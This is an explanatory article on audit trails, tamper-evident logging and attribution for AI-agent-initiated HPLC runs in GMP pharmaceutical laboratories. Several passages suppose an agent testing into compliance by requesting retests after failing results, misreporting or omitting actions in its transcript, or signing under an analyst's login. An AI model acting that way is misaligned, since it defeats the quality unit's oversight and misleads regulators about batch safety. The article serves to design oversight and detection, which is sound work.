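# Audit trails and approval gates for AI-initiated runs in regulated laboratories

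## What a quality-control laboratory must be able to prove

A pharmaceutical quality-control laboratory tests medicines, and their ingredients and packaging, against written specifications. A manufacturer may not sell a batch until the laboratory has results for it and the people responsible have accepted them. The rules for this work are called good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in American texts, with a "c" for "current"). Under these rules, the laboratory must produce correct results and be able to show an inspector, perhaps years later, who ran each analysis, by which method, on which instrument, and what happened to every result, including unfavorable ones.

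Computers have long controlled laboratory instruments. Now an agent, a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, can also request an analysis that no person ordered. An ordinary analysis and the records it leaves are the easiest way to see what the laboratory would then have to prove.

### How a test result decides a batch

In the American Code of Federal Regulations, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires a firm to determine in the laboratory that each batch meets its final specifications before release, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. The firm may release short-lived radioactive drugs before sterility testing ends. It must not release a batch that fails. The quality unit, the people legally responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, results and batches, reviews all production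 and control records before deciding whether to release a batch. The firm must investigate any unexplained discrepancy and extend the investigation to other batches that may share the fault.

European law has a similar arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Directive (EU) 2017/1572* (2017) requires the head of quality control to be independent of production and a named "qualified person" to certify each batch. At that point the firm considers the laboratory results along with the production conditions, the checks made during manufacture, the manufacturing documents and the finished pack. One failing assay can still hold up a batch that otherwise looks fine, which gives people a reason to want a different result.

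### One run, from request to reported result

A laboratory might, for example, use high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) to assay a tablet, which means measuring how much active ingredient it contains. A pump pushes liquid through a column, a tube packed with fine particles. The substances in the sample move through the column at different speeds, so they leave at different times. A detector at the far end records a signal that peaks as each substance passes, and the area under each peak is proportional to the amount of that substance. A run is one analytical sequence on such an instrument, covering standards, samples, processing and reported results.

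Testing begins with a request, in which someone logs the sample and the test it needs, usually in a laboratory information management system (LIMS), a database of samples, tests due and results. The American regulations require the laboratory to record the sample's source, quantity and lot number, and the dates it was taken and received.

The analyst then selects a saved method in the chromatography data system (CDS), the software that controls chromatographs, stores raw data and calculates results. The method fixes the instrument's settings, such as flow rate and column temperature, and how the software turns signal into numbers. The World Health Organization's *Good chromatography practices* (2020) states a preference for authorised staff to create and save methods, and for nobody to modify the selected one without approval.

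The next step is the sequence, an ordered list of injections of blanks (solvent with no drug), standards (solutions of known concentration) and samples. Someone has to check the vials in the tray against this list before the first injection, because two swapped vials can produce a normal-looking chromatogram for the wrong batch.

Before the analyst injects any sample, the instrument has to pass a system suitability test, which checks as part of the run that the instrument and method perform well enough for the results to count. The analyst injects the same standard several times, and the software calculates the relative standard deviation of the peak areas (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Where the method calls for it, the software also calculates how well neighbouring peaks separate and how symmetrical they are. LCGC International's *Are You Sure You Understand USP <621>?*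 (2024), a trade journal column, stresses that the test covers the whole system (chromatograph, column, liquid and software) on one day. The test does not replace the separate qualification of the instrument, in which engineers measure the pump against a calibrated flow meter, for example.

The instrument then analyses the samples, measuring a standard at set intervals to detect any drift. The WHO guide requires the suitability criteria to be met throughout the analysis.

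The software then integrates the peaks by drawing a baseline under each one and measuring the area above it. This is routine when the peaks are clean and well separated, but when they overlap or the baseline drifts, somebody has to decide where a peak begins and ends. The WHO guide allows trained users to set baselines by hand only in exceptional cases and with a recorded justification.

In its simplest form the calculation is a comparison with the standard:

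$$\text{assay (\% of label)} = \frac{A_{sample}}{A_{standard}} \times \frac{C_{standard}}{C_{nominal}} \times P$$

$A$ is a peak area, and $C_{standard}$ is the concentration of the standard. $C_{nominal}$ is the concentration the sample solution would have if the tablet held exactly what its label states, and $P$ is the purity of the standard in percent. In an invented example, the standard gives an area of 1,500 and the sample 1,420, both concentrations are 0.100 mg/mL, and the standard is 100% pure. The assay is then 94.7%, so the tablet fails a specification of 95.0% to 105.0%.

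A second person then reviews the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance. U.S. law requires both the tester and the reviewer to initial or sign. The result, compared with its specification, goes into the LIMS and then to the quality unit.

### The records a run leaves behind

Raw data, which the WHO guide calls "source data", are the first capture of a measurement. In the assay they are the detector signal for each injection, before anyone has drawn a baseline. Metadata are the information needed to understand the data. In *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug manufacturers, notes that the number 23 means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. For a chromatogram the metadata include the instrument's identity, the user's name, the time, the integration settings and the audit trail, which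 is the secure, time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted data.

An electronic record is information that a computer system creates and keeps in digital form, such as the chromatogram file with its metadata. A printout does not replace the file because the file is what the FDA calls "dynamic", meaning that a reviewer can open it, move the baseline and see how the peak changes. An electronic signature is the digital counterpart of a handwritten one, as when the second person signs off the assay in the CDS. It can have the same legal force if the firm's controls link it securely to the record and identify the person who signed.

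Regulators summarize their expectations for data integrity with the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The WHO guide treats these four as implicit in the original five, so the plus mostly adds emphasis.

| Attribute | Example from the run |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The CDS stores the analyst's own user name with each injection. A shared login would defeat this. |
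| Legible | A reviewer can open the chromatogram and read its settings years later. |
| Contemporaneous | The CDS saves each injection as it finishes, not all of them when the sequence ends. |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the signal file or a true copy of it, not just a picture of the peak. |
| Accurate | The sample weight in the calculation matches the balance's own record. |
| Complete | An injection that the analyst aborted stays in the record, with an explanation. |
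| Consistent | The time stamps agree with the order of the sequence. |
| Enduring | A backup at another site survives the failure of the laboratory's disk. |
| Available | An inspector can see the file at any time in the retention period. |

In the United States, that period lasts at least one year past the batch's expiry date. The European Union sets the same minimum, or five years from the batch's certification if that is longer.

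### Why regulators distrust an unrecorded choice

If the analyst redraws the baseline slightly lower for the tablet that assayed at 94.7%, and the sample's peak area grows by half a percent to 1,427, the assay becomes 95.1% and the tablet passes. Either baseline might look reasonable to a chemist. If the laboratory keeps only the second, nobody who reads the record can tell that there was a choice.

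An analyst has many opportunities to influence the result of a run. She can abort an injection when the peak starts to look small, or inject the sample beforehand in a run labelled "test" and use the result to decide what to do about the official one. The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for sampling and testing to get a particular result or to overcome an unacceptable one. It considers it a violation to use real samples in test or equilibration runs to disguise this practice.

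The best-known early case is Able Laboratories, a New Jersey maker of generic drugs, where inspectors found that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones. The FDA published the inspectors' observations in 2005, and Chromatography Online's *What's Good About the WHO Good Chromatography Practices Guidance?* traces the history of falsification in chromatography data systems back to them. Such problems continued after the company closed. LCGC International cites a 2024 warning letter to Grupo Quimico about suitability tests that used sample injections and had no acceptance criteria, and a 2022 letter to Aspire Pharmaceuticals about trial injections and testing into compliance.

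FDA guidance lets a laboratory disregard a run whose suitability injections fail, which is sensible because results from a faulty instrument are not evidence about the tablets. But LCGC International reports that some chromatographers have used this rule to discard out-of-specification results. Once they have a bad result, they need the check on the standard to fail so that they can disregard the run. A failed check is therefore not always a sign of caution, and regulators take a strong interest in runs that have one.

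Some technically sound practices have also become suspect. Analysts used to inject a "typical sample" before an impurity test to see whether the peak for a trace impurity was separate from the large peak beside it. According to LCGC International, inspectors would now class this as a trial injection, unless the material is well characterised and easy to tell apart from a typical batch. The analyst's intentions hardly matter, because innocent and dishonest trial injections leave the same record.

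Regulators require laboratories to keep all their test data. The FDA expects the chromatography data system (CDS) to save each injection on completion, and the laboratory to explain aborted injections and retain every reprocessed result. A firm may exclude a result from the decision on a batch if it has a documented scientific reason, but the result must stay in the record. The quality unit must still receive the original data, along with the investigation that justified the exclusion.

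### Which of these rules bind

In the United States the regulations are law. Under the statute behind them, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker's methods or controls do not conform to good manufacturing practice, even when the tablets are good. The FDA's 2018 document is guidance, so "should" marks a recommendation, and a firm may take another approach if it satisfies the regulations. That freedom is limited because many of the recommendations are ways of meeting a binding duty. For example, a firm that does not save each injection as it finishes must still document its work at the time of performance, and would need to explain to an inspector how it does so.

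Documents on test methods differ in how binding they are. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) is the official compendium of drug standards. Its chapters numbered below 1000 are mandatory where they apply, as LCGC International explains, and those from 1000 to 1999 are informational. Chapter 621, on chromatography, is therefore mandatory where it applies. The WHO guide is advisory, and a second instalment of Chromatography Online's review (2021) criticizes it for using "should" where "must" is needed.

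The legal force of the European rules is less clear. The European Commission's 2017 directive, which member states must write into national law, requires manufacturers to validate electronic systems that replace written documents and to maintain audit trails. Manufacturers and authorities "shall take into account" a set of detailed guidelines with numbered annexes when they interpret the directive. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from the drug industry's international federation (IFPMA), objects to a draft annex on AI and calls the annexes "regulation, not just guidance". That seems too strong as a reading of the directive, because a duty to take a text into account leaves room for a reasoned departure from it. But it may be nearly right in an inspection, since the inspector must also use the guidelines to interpret the directive.

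The EU published its pharmaceutical reform on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most provisions apply from December 2028 (Europa Press, *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*). The reform includes a new directive that replaces Directive 2001/83/EC, the parent of the GMP directive, and member states must again write it into national law, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff in *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). For now, a laboratory has to work from the existing texts.

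Laboratories outside drug manufacturing are subject to other systems. ISO/IEC 17025 sets general competence requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. It includes some levels of chromatograph qualification, as EDQM's *Qualification of Equipment Annex 1 Qualification of Liquid Chromatography Equipment* notes, but does not involve batch release. Good laboratory practice governs non-clinical safety studies, so its requirements apply to a study and its samples. WHO's *Guideline on bioanalytical method validation and study sample analysis* applies them to sample analysis on that basis.

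### Three ways a run can start by itself

Automation is not new, and the Code of Federal Regulations allows automatic equipment, including computers, if the firm routinely checks it under a written programme. The important thing to record is how the software came to start the run.

A run may follow a schedule. Manufacturers store samples of their products and test them at intervals to justify the expiry date, and American law requires a written stability programme that sets those intervals. At month twelve, the laboratory information management system (LIMS) can open the test request automatically. People still chose this run, perhaps years before, and an inspector who wants to know why it took place can find it listed in the programme.

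The software may follow a fixed rule. A Thermo Fisher technical note on an assay of the HIV drug nevirapine describes one such rule in Chromeleon, the company's chromatography data system. The software evaluates the suitability injection against each criterion and then continues with the next injection, reinjects the same solution or aborts the sequence. This rule controls a run already under way, but a laboratory could write a rule of the same form to start a new one. Unlike a schedule, such a rule makes the action depend on the data. The same data still lead to the same action, so a reviewer with the rule and the data can work out what the software should have done.

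An AI agent may also initiate a run that no programme lists and no rule calls for. For example, it might review the last twenty assays of a product, detect a slow decline and request an extra run on a retained sample. That run could be very useful, but the model generated the reason for it, and given the same data again, it might request a different run or none. The laboratory therefore needs a record, made at the time, of why the agent chose that sample and why it requested the run then. For a scheduled run, approved documents already supply those reasons.

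The second difference is probably more serious: an agent can see a failing result and request another test. If it keeps requesting tests until one passes, it has tested into compliance, whether or not anyone intended it to. A calendar cannot do this because it does not respond to results. A badly written rule could, but the quality unit can read the rule and reject it before the first injection. With an agent, the fault may show only in the pattern of its requests, so a record of only the runs that went ahead could miss it.

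None of this makes AI-initiated runs unlawful. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), observes that existing rules do not specifically address AI, and argues that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition". On that reading, the existing duties apply unchanged, though their drafters did not have AI requests in mind.

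A language model might only read the stability programme and submit the test due that day. Whether that run counts as scheduled or as the model's choice depends on what the model was free to submit. If it could have named another sample or method, the laboratory cannot cite the programme as the reason for the run until something other than the model has checked that the request matches the programme entry.

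## The audit trail and what it must contain

The audit trail should let a reviewer reconstruct how an electronic record reached its current contents. For the tablet that assayed at 94.7%, it would show that result, when somebody moved the baseline, and the new result of 95.1%. Alstrup (2024), an inspector at the Danish Medicines Agency, compares electronic records from a system without a validated audit trail to documents written in pencil, with a rubber at the other end. His slides also quote an OECD definition that covers activities affecting the "content or meaning" of a record. Relabelling a vial, for example, affects meaning because it changes which batch the numbers describe, even if the numbers stay the same.

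The rules on audit trails mostly concern changes to existing data. An agent that requests a run creates something new, which the rules cover in less detail.

### What the rules require

Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions on which the FDA accepts electronic records in place of paper. For closed systems, meaning those whose access the firm controls, § 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that independently records when operators create, modify or delete electronic records. Changes must not obscure previously recorded information. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA read and copy it.

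Paragraph (e) does not require a reason for a change, and it does not expressly require the name of the person who made it. The need for a name comes from neighbouring paragraphs, which limit access to authorized individuals and hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures. The clause dates from 1997, and Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, still counts it among the most under-implemented requirements for computerized systems. He criticizes teams that reduce it to logging who changed what and when. Under the clause's wording, such a log is inadequate if it omits the creation and deletion of records, or if new values overwrite old ones.

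A separate American rule, section 211.194(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), requires laboratory records to include complete data from all tests needed to show that a product meets its specifications. The rule doesn't mention audit trails, and a laboratory with a flawless trail can still break it, for instance by leaving a logged injection out of the file that goes to the quality unit. Spectroscopy's *How Complete Are Your Data?* asks whether "complete data" includes the electronic files or only the printouts. The files must be included, because the FDA regards a chromatogram as a dynamic record. Backups must also be "exact and complete", according to Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance*, a reprint of the agency's text, and a backup without the audit trail would hardly qualify.

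Section 211.194 does require a reason in one case. A laboratory that modifies an established test method must record why, along with data showing that the modified method is at least as accurate and reliable (FindLaw, *§ 21.211.194 Laboratory records*). This rule therefore requires an explanation when an agent proposes a different method, but not when it proposes another run by the approved method.

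The current European text is clause 9 of the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the GMP guidelines on computerised systems. Under this clause, firms should consider, based on a risk assessment, building into the system a record of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. They should document the reason for each one, be able to convert the trail into a generally intelligible form, and review it regularly. The wording "consideration should be given" is weak, but the 2017 directive already obliges manufacturers to maintain audit trails, so a firm has little room to conclude from its risk assessment that it needs none.

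A July 2025 draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* is far more specific. PIC/S is the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, through which national inspectorates align their rules.

| | § 11.10(e), United States | Annex 11, 2011 | Draft Annex 11, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Not stated in the clause; other paragraphs tie actions to authorized people | Identity of operators who enter, change, confirm or delete data (clause 12.4) | The user, and the user's role if there are several |
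| What | Actions that create, modify or delete records | GMP-relevant changes and deletions | All manual user interactions, including the data changed |
| When | Date and time | Date and time (clause 12.4) | Date, time and, where applicable, time zone, recorded at the event |
| Why | Not mentioned | Reason for a change or deletion | The system prompts for a reason when a new value replaces an old one |
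| Old and new value | Changes must not obscure earlier information | Printouts for batch release can show whether data changed (clause 8.2) | Both values |
| Editing the trail | The trail must be "secure" | Not mentioned | No user can edit it |
| Switching it off | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | On and locked at all times, with an exception for some administrators |

That exception seems inconsistent with "at all times". The draft allows systems in which somebody can deactivate the trail, provided that only an administrator with no part in GMP work can do so and that the deactivation creates an entry. It probably allows this because somebody usually needs access to the software's settings.

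The "why" row has a gap that matters more for AI-initiated runs. Neither the American clause nor either version of Annex 11 requires a reason when a user creates a record. The 2011 annex requires one when data are changed or deleted, and the draft only when a new value replaces an old one, so neither rule covers a request for an extra assay, which creates a new record. Approved documents give the reason for a scheduled run, but when an agent devises the run, the laboratory has to make the reason a compulsory field in the request without waiting for a regulator to require it.

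The draft also leaves unclear whether the audit trail covers an agent's commands. Its trail captures "manual user interactions", and a command that an agent sends through a software interface may not count as manual. The American clause refers to "operator" entries, which is hardly clearer. The draft's glossary is broader and defines an audit trail by the events in a record's life, regardless of who or what caused them. A laboratory that logs an agent's commands exactly as it logs a person's clicks will satisfy either reading, but it still has to decide whose name goes in the "who" field.

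### Where the European revision stands

The revision of Annex 11 is slow. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S started it with their *Concept Paper on the revision of Annex 11* (2022). The consultation on the full draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 (PIC/S, *Joint Stakeholders Consultation on the Revision of Chapter 4*, 2025). In April 2026, an EMA official told an industry conference that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer (Paris, *European GMP Regulations*, 2026).

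EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text to the European Commission, along with a revised chapter on documentation and the new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three as works in progress. Inspectors of human medicines therefore still apply the 2011 annex, and any clause of the draft could still change. The draft is nevertheless a fair guide to what the inspectorates want, because their own working group wrote it.

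Makers of veterinary medicines already have a binding text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), which has applied directly, without national legislation, since 16 July 2026. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* notes that requirements which guidance used to express as "should" now read "shall", although the aim is still to align with existing GMP principles. The rules on computerised systems are in Annex IV, according to GMP Publishing's *Veterinary GMP 2026*, and the European Commission's *Table of correspondence* (2025) matches the regulation's provisions to the older guidelines. A veterinary laboratory therefore has to check its audit trail against each requirement in Annex IV, and cannot justify a departure by saying that it considered the text. A laboratory that tests both human and veterinary medicines on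 the same chromatographs would do well to configure them for whichever wording is stricter.

### One change in four logs

Software that runs an agent produces many logs, but it is unsafe to assume that one of them already serves as the audit trail. Suppose an agent with permission to reprocess data has the chromatography data system (CDS) redraw the baseline for the failing tablet, and the assay result rises from 94.7% to 95.1%.

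Each server involved keeps a system log of technical messages for the engineers who maintain it. The log might show that a service account connected at 14:03 and that the CDS wrote to its database, but it contains nothing about baselines or tablets. It can still be useful, because someone who deletes a database file from outside the CDS may leave a trace in the system log but none in the CDS.

An agent acts by calling tools, meaning it sends a named command with some settings to another program and receives a reply. The tool-call log would contain the command to reprocess injection 7 with a baseline starting at 5.8 minutes, and the reply "accepted". The log records the request exactly, but it is a poor record of the effect. If the CDS queued the job and the processing then failed, the log would still read "accepted". It would include the old result of 94.7% only if a tool had returned it.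 If an analyst moved the baseline again by hand ten minutes later, the log would not show the change.

The chat transcript records the text that passed between a person and the model. It may include a full explanation for a command, for example that the old baseline cut off the front of the peak. But the model generated that explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, and it may not describe what led to the command. A model can also report an action that it never carried out, or omit one that it did. The transcript is evidence of what the model wrote, but a reviewer needs another record to establish what happened to the data.

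The CDS audit trail contains what the regulations require: the account, the time, the old and new baselines, and a reason if the software is set to require one. It may well omit what the agent read, because opening a result changes nothing and a trail of changes need not include it. The most important question in the case is whether the agent had seen the failing 94.7% before it asked for a new baseline, and only the tool-call log is likely to show this.

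The laboratory needs both the audit trail and the tool-call log, and a way to match their entries. The simplest way is a request number that the agent's software attaches to each command and the CDS copies into its audit trail entry. For an AI-initiated run, the tool-call log is also very likely part of the "complete data", since it may hold the only contemporaneous record of what prompted the test. But developers often keep such logs as ordinary text files that anyone with access to the server can edit, which would not be acceptable for a GMP record.

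### Making alterations visible

None of the clauses above prescribes a technique for protecting the trail. Engineers usually aim for tamper evidence, which means that someone may still be able to alter an entry, but not without leaving a trace.

The first step is append-only storage. The software can add an entry to the log but has no command to alter or remove one, so a correction is a new entry that refers to the old one. This satisfies the American rule against obscuring earlier information. An administrator with access to the underlying disk could still change the log, which is one reason the draft annex keeps administrators out of GMP work.

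The clocks have to agree as well. Suppose the CDS calculates a failing result at 14:02, and the agent reads it and requests a repeat at 14:03. If the clock on the agent's server is three minutes slow, its log puts the request at 14:00. Anyone comparing the two logs will conclude that the agent requested the repeat before the failing result existed, and so could not have been reacting to it. Both machines should take their time from the same source, and the laboratory should record any clock correction. A cloud server that logs in universal time while the laboratory uses local time creates the same problem with a larger discrepancy, which is the reason for the draft's request for a time zone.

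A hash chain then ties the entries to each other. A hash function $H$ turns any input into a short value, always the same value for the same input. In a chain, the input for each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i)$$

A toy function simple enough to check on a calculator can show the effect. Each entry is a number $m$, and $H(a, m)$ is the remainder when $31a + 17m$ is divided by 997. The chain starts from an agreed value, $h_0 = 1$.

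| Entry | Content | $m$ | $31h_{i-1} + 17m$ | $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CDS calculates an assay of 94.7% | 947 | 16,130 | 178 |
| 2 | New baseline, assay now 95.1% | 951 | 21,685 | 748 |
| 3 | Reviewer number 12 signs | 12 | 23,392 | 461 |

Now somebody changes entry 1 from 947 to 951 to make it look as though the tablet passed the first time. A program that checks the chain recalculates the first hash and gets 246, but the log has 178. The forger can replace 178 with 246, but the first hash is used to calculate the second, which should now be 862, and the log has 748. If the forger corrects that too, the third hash should be 7, but the log has 461. The program would also detect the deletion of entry 2, because calculating entry 3's hash directly after entry 1's gives 737 instead of 461.

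Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The toy function has only 997 possible outputs, so a forger could find a substitute entry in moments.

Even with a good function, the forger in this example can recalculate every hash from entry 1 to the end, since the function is no secret, and produce a consistent chain. The laboratory can stop him by keeping a copy of the last value, 461, where he cannot reach it, such as in a system that the quality unit controls or on a signed printed report. The PIC/S draft suggests a similar measure for electronic records that people sign on paper. The firm calculates a hash of the record and prints it on the signature page, so that a later change to the record invalidates the signature.

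If the chain matches a trustworthy copy of the last hash, that is strong evidence that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries up to that point since the copy was made. If the failing result and the agent's request are in the same chain, a reviewer can also tell which was recorded first without relying on any clock.

The chain does not show whether entries are missing from the end of the log. If somebody deletes entry 3, the remaining chain ends at 748 and passes every check. The copy of 461 or a separate count of entries would expose the deletion, but only for entries that existed when the laboratory made the copy or count. If the laboratory copies the value once a day, somebody could delete up to a day's entries from the end of the log without being detected.

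A valid hash chain does not show that the software logged every event. If the chromatography data system wrote nothing when an analyst aborted an injection, the chain links the entries on either side and remains valid. Reviewers can detect the omission only by comparing the trail with something outside it, such as the autosampler's own count of injections. For an agent's requests, the software can write the entry first and pass the request on only if the write succeeds, so it never acts without a record.

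The hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, including any invented explanation in the reason field. Someone still has to read the entries and judge whether they make sense.

### Reviewing the trail

The American clause requires the trail to be available for the agency to read, but the firm's own duty to read it comes from the quality unit's general review of records before release. The 2011 annex calls for regular review but does not define "regularly". The draft goes much further, calling for a written procedure for each system or type of system that specifies who reviews what, and when. Review should be done before batch release unless the firm can justify the risk of finding a problem later. Under the draft, the qualified person should also have access to any review that bears directly on the batch's release.

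The reviewer should be someone not directly involved in the work. The analyst who approved the agent's request took part in that work, so on a natural reading someone else should review the trail. A second copy of the same model is doubtful as an independent reviewer, because it may tend to accept the same reasoning.

Nobody can read everything. If a sequence leaves 600 entries, most of them will record routine saves, and a person who scrolls through them all will soon stop noticing anything. The draft concedes that reviewing every entry may not be effective and asks for targeted, risk-based reviews. In practice that often means review by exception, in which the software picks out entries that match fixed rules and a person examines only those. Sensible rules for a chromatography laboratory would pick out:

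- baselines that somebody drew by hand
- aborted injections
- any injection processed again after it already had a result
- changes to sample weights after the run
- changes to the system clock or the audit-trail settings

The reviewer then opens the chromatogram beside each flagged entry and checks whether the stated reason is justified. A reason such as "Integration corrected" does little to explain the change. The draft treats this check as a key part of the review.

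Review by exception catches only the violations its rules flag, so a laboratory ought to test those rules by planting known violations in a copy of the data and checking which ones are flagged. The draft lists omissions among the things a review should detect, but almost any filter will miss them because it works only on entries that exist. The autosampler's injection count is again the better check for omissions.

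A reviewer who works run by run can also miss a fault that every run shares. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client had an AI tool that proposed a risk class for each deviation (a departure from procedure). The quality team approved the proposals one at a time, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then sorted them by site and showed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile". This site did packaging, so those words were missing and the model scored its deviations too low, including some that should have been high. This is one consultant's account of one client, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible and would also apply to an agent's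 requests.

Suppose that in one quarter an agent sees 300 results comfortably inside specification and requests an extra run after 3 of them. It also sees 15 results at or near a limit and requests an extra run after 12. Each request has a plausible reason attached, so a reviewer looking at one run at a time would not notice that the agent requests extra runs after 80% of the borderline results and 1% of the others. The reviewer can use this pattern to choose which records to open next, and check whether the first result still counted when the quality unit decided on the batch. The pattern alone does not prove testing into compliance, because a borderline result can be a good reason to test again.

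The draft encourages the use of tools in audit-trail review, and a laboratory might reasonably want to use a language model. A fixed rule can catch an empty reason field, but not a reason such as "integration corrected" that explains nothing, or a sentence that an analyst has pasted into forty entries with small variations. A model might well catch both, and could read all 600 entries without tiring.

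A demonstration on a few well-chosen entries does not show whether an audit trail review tool catches the violations that matter. A fair test would plant violations in trails, give the trails to both the tool and experienced reviewers, and count the misses and false alarms for each. Testing the reviewers would be necessary, at least if the draft Annex 22 keeps its present form. Bhandari explains in Pharmaceutical Online that the draft would hold a model to at least the performance of the process it replaces, so the firm needs a measured baseline for the people who do the work today. He adds that most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

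His deviation tool is a warning here too. A model trained on one vendor's audit trails might fail to find that vendor's phrases in another's and rate everything as routine. The harm depends on what the laboratory lets the tool decide. If the tool only adds entries to the list the fixed rules produce, a miss leaves the reviewer no worse off than before. If it removes entries from that list to save the reviewer time, a miss can hide the redrawn baseline from the only person who would have questioned it.

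## Who started the run

When an analyst starts an assay, the chromatography data system (CDS) stores her user name. That name identifies the person who chose to run the assay, had permission to run it, and will have to explain it if an inspector asks. When an AI agent requests the run, a different person or system may fill each of these roles, but the "user" field still holds only one name.

Regulators call the underlying requirement attribution. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a blog post by the British medicines regulator, says the identity of the person completing a record should be unambiguous. Later guidance for inspectors from PIC/S (2021) is broader and says it should be possible to identify "the individual or computerised system" that performed a task, and when. Under that wording, an agent can appear in the "who" field, but the wording doesn't cover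 who wanted the task done or who allowed it.

### Four roles behind one button

Attribution for an AI-initiated run has to mean that a reviewer can tell from the record who or what filled each of four roles. The table compares an assay that a fictional analyst, Rossi, starts herself with one that an agent requests.

| Role | Rossi starts the assay | An agent requests the assay |
|---|---|---|
| Requester: chose the sample, the test and the moment | Rossi | The agent |
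| Acting software: sent the command to the instrument | The CDS | The agent's software, which passed the command to the CDS |
| Authoriser: the person who allowed this run | Rossi, within the limits of her job | The person who approved the request, or who signed the rule that allows such requests |
| Accountable person: must answer for the run | Rossi and her manager | The named owner of the process |

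The requester is the hardest role to identify, because people give agents instructions. If Rossi types "assay the retained sample of batch 12 again", she is the requester and the agent only passes on her request. If she types "look for anything unusual in this product" and the agent chooses to assay batch 12, the agent is the requester. The laboratory can only tell these cases apart if it keeps what she typed.

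The 2025 draft revision of the European documentation rules, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, makes the "regulated user" accountable for the integrity of records that artificial intelligence produces or processes. That term means the company, according to the glossary in the companion draft on computerised systems, which Part 11 Solutions reproduces as *EU Draft Annex 11*. The company also needs a named person who is accountable, because an inspector who wants to know why batch 12 was tested twice needs someone to ask. The process owner, a role already in the European Commission's 2011 annex, is suitable because the annex defines it as the person responsible for the business process.

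### An account but no signature

An account lets someone or something use a system. A signature commits the signer to what the record states, for example that she reviewed a result and accepts it. An agent can have an account, but the rules on signatures don't allow it to sign.

The American rules are in Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997). It defines an electronic signature as symbols that an individual executes, adopts or authorizes as the legally binding equivalent of that individual's handwritten signature. Under § 11.100, each signature must be unique to one individual, and the firm may not reassign it. The firm must verify the individual's identity before assigning the signature, and must certify to the FDA that its electronic signatures are meant to be as binding as handwritten ones. The word "individual" matters because American drug law counts a corporation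 as a "person". If any "person" could sign, a firm might argue that its software signs on its behalf.

For signatures that don't rely on biometrics such as fingerprints, Section 11.200 rules out the argument, based on the word "authorizes", that Rossi has signed if she authorizes the agent to apply her signature. These signatures need at least two components, such as a user code and a password, and only their genuine owner may use them. The firm must also ensure that nobody else can misuse a signature unless at least two people collaborate. An agent that stores both components doesn't meet this requirement, because it can apply the signature without anyone's collaboration.

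European GMP guidelines are less explicit about whether a signer must be human. Clause 14 of the 2011 annex covers the effect, linking and dating of electronic signatures but doesn't address this, although clause 15 allows only qualified persons to certify a batch. The draft, in Part 11 Solutions' copy, largely resolves this by saying that a displayed signature should include the user's full name and defining a user as an individual. The EU's general law on electronic identification, Regulation 910/2014, also defines a signatory as a natural person. It gives companies a separate electronic seal, which could help show that an agent's log came from the firm's own system, but not that anyone approved the request.

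A strict reader of Part 11 might say the agent cannot have an account, because § 11.10(d) limits system access to "authorized individuals". That reading would also rule out the accounts that laboratory systems have long used to exchange data with nobody logged in, and clause 5 of the 2011 annex expressly provides for such exchanges. It is safer to treat the agent as part of a system that authorised people control. Its account would then have a named owner and could submit requests, but could not sign, change methods or administer the system.

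### Four cases that break the record

Suppose the agent logs in as Rossi because that was the quickest way to set it up. The CDS names her as the user for a run she may never have heard of, so the record is wrong about both who requested the run and which software acted. Within one continuous session, Part 11 requires every signature component for the first signing but only one for later signings, and that one must be something only the individual can use. If the agent controls Rossi's open session and has her password, it can sign the rest of the day's results in her name. Her own work also comes into doubt, because a reviewer who learns of the shared login can no longer tell which of that month's entries she made.

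Three agents and the laboratory information management system all connect to the chromatography data system as "lab-service", so the audit trail shows only that one of the four reprocessed injection 7. The draft annex treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. Under the 2021 PIC/S guidance, each agent needs its own account, because "lab-service" doesn't identify the computerised system that did the work. This holds even if the annex's ban doesn't cover accounts shared only by software, as a firm might argue because the annex defines users as individuals.

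Agents can also call other agents. An agent that monitors trends might notice a decline and ask a scheduling agent to book an extra assay on batch 12. The scheduler finds no retained sample of batch 12 and books batch 13 instead. The CDS shows only the scheduler's account. To fill the four roles, every request has to include the number of the request that caused it, so that the chain can be traced back to the agent or person who started it. The trend agent requested an assay, but the scheduler is the requester for the choice of batch 13 because it made that choice. If Rossi approved the test on batch 12, nobody has authorised the run that took place. An approval shouldn't carry over to a later request with different contents.

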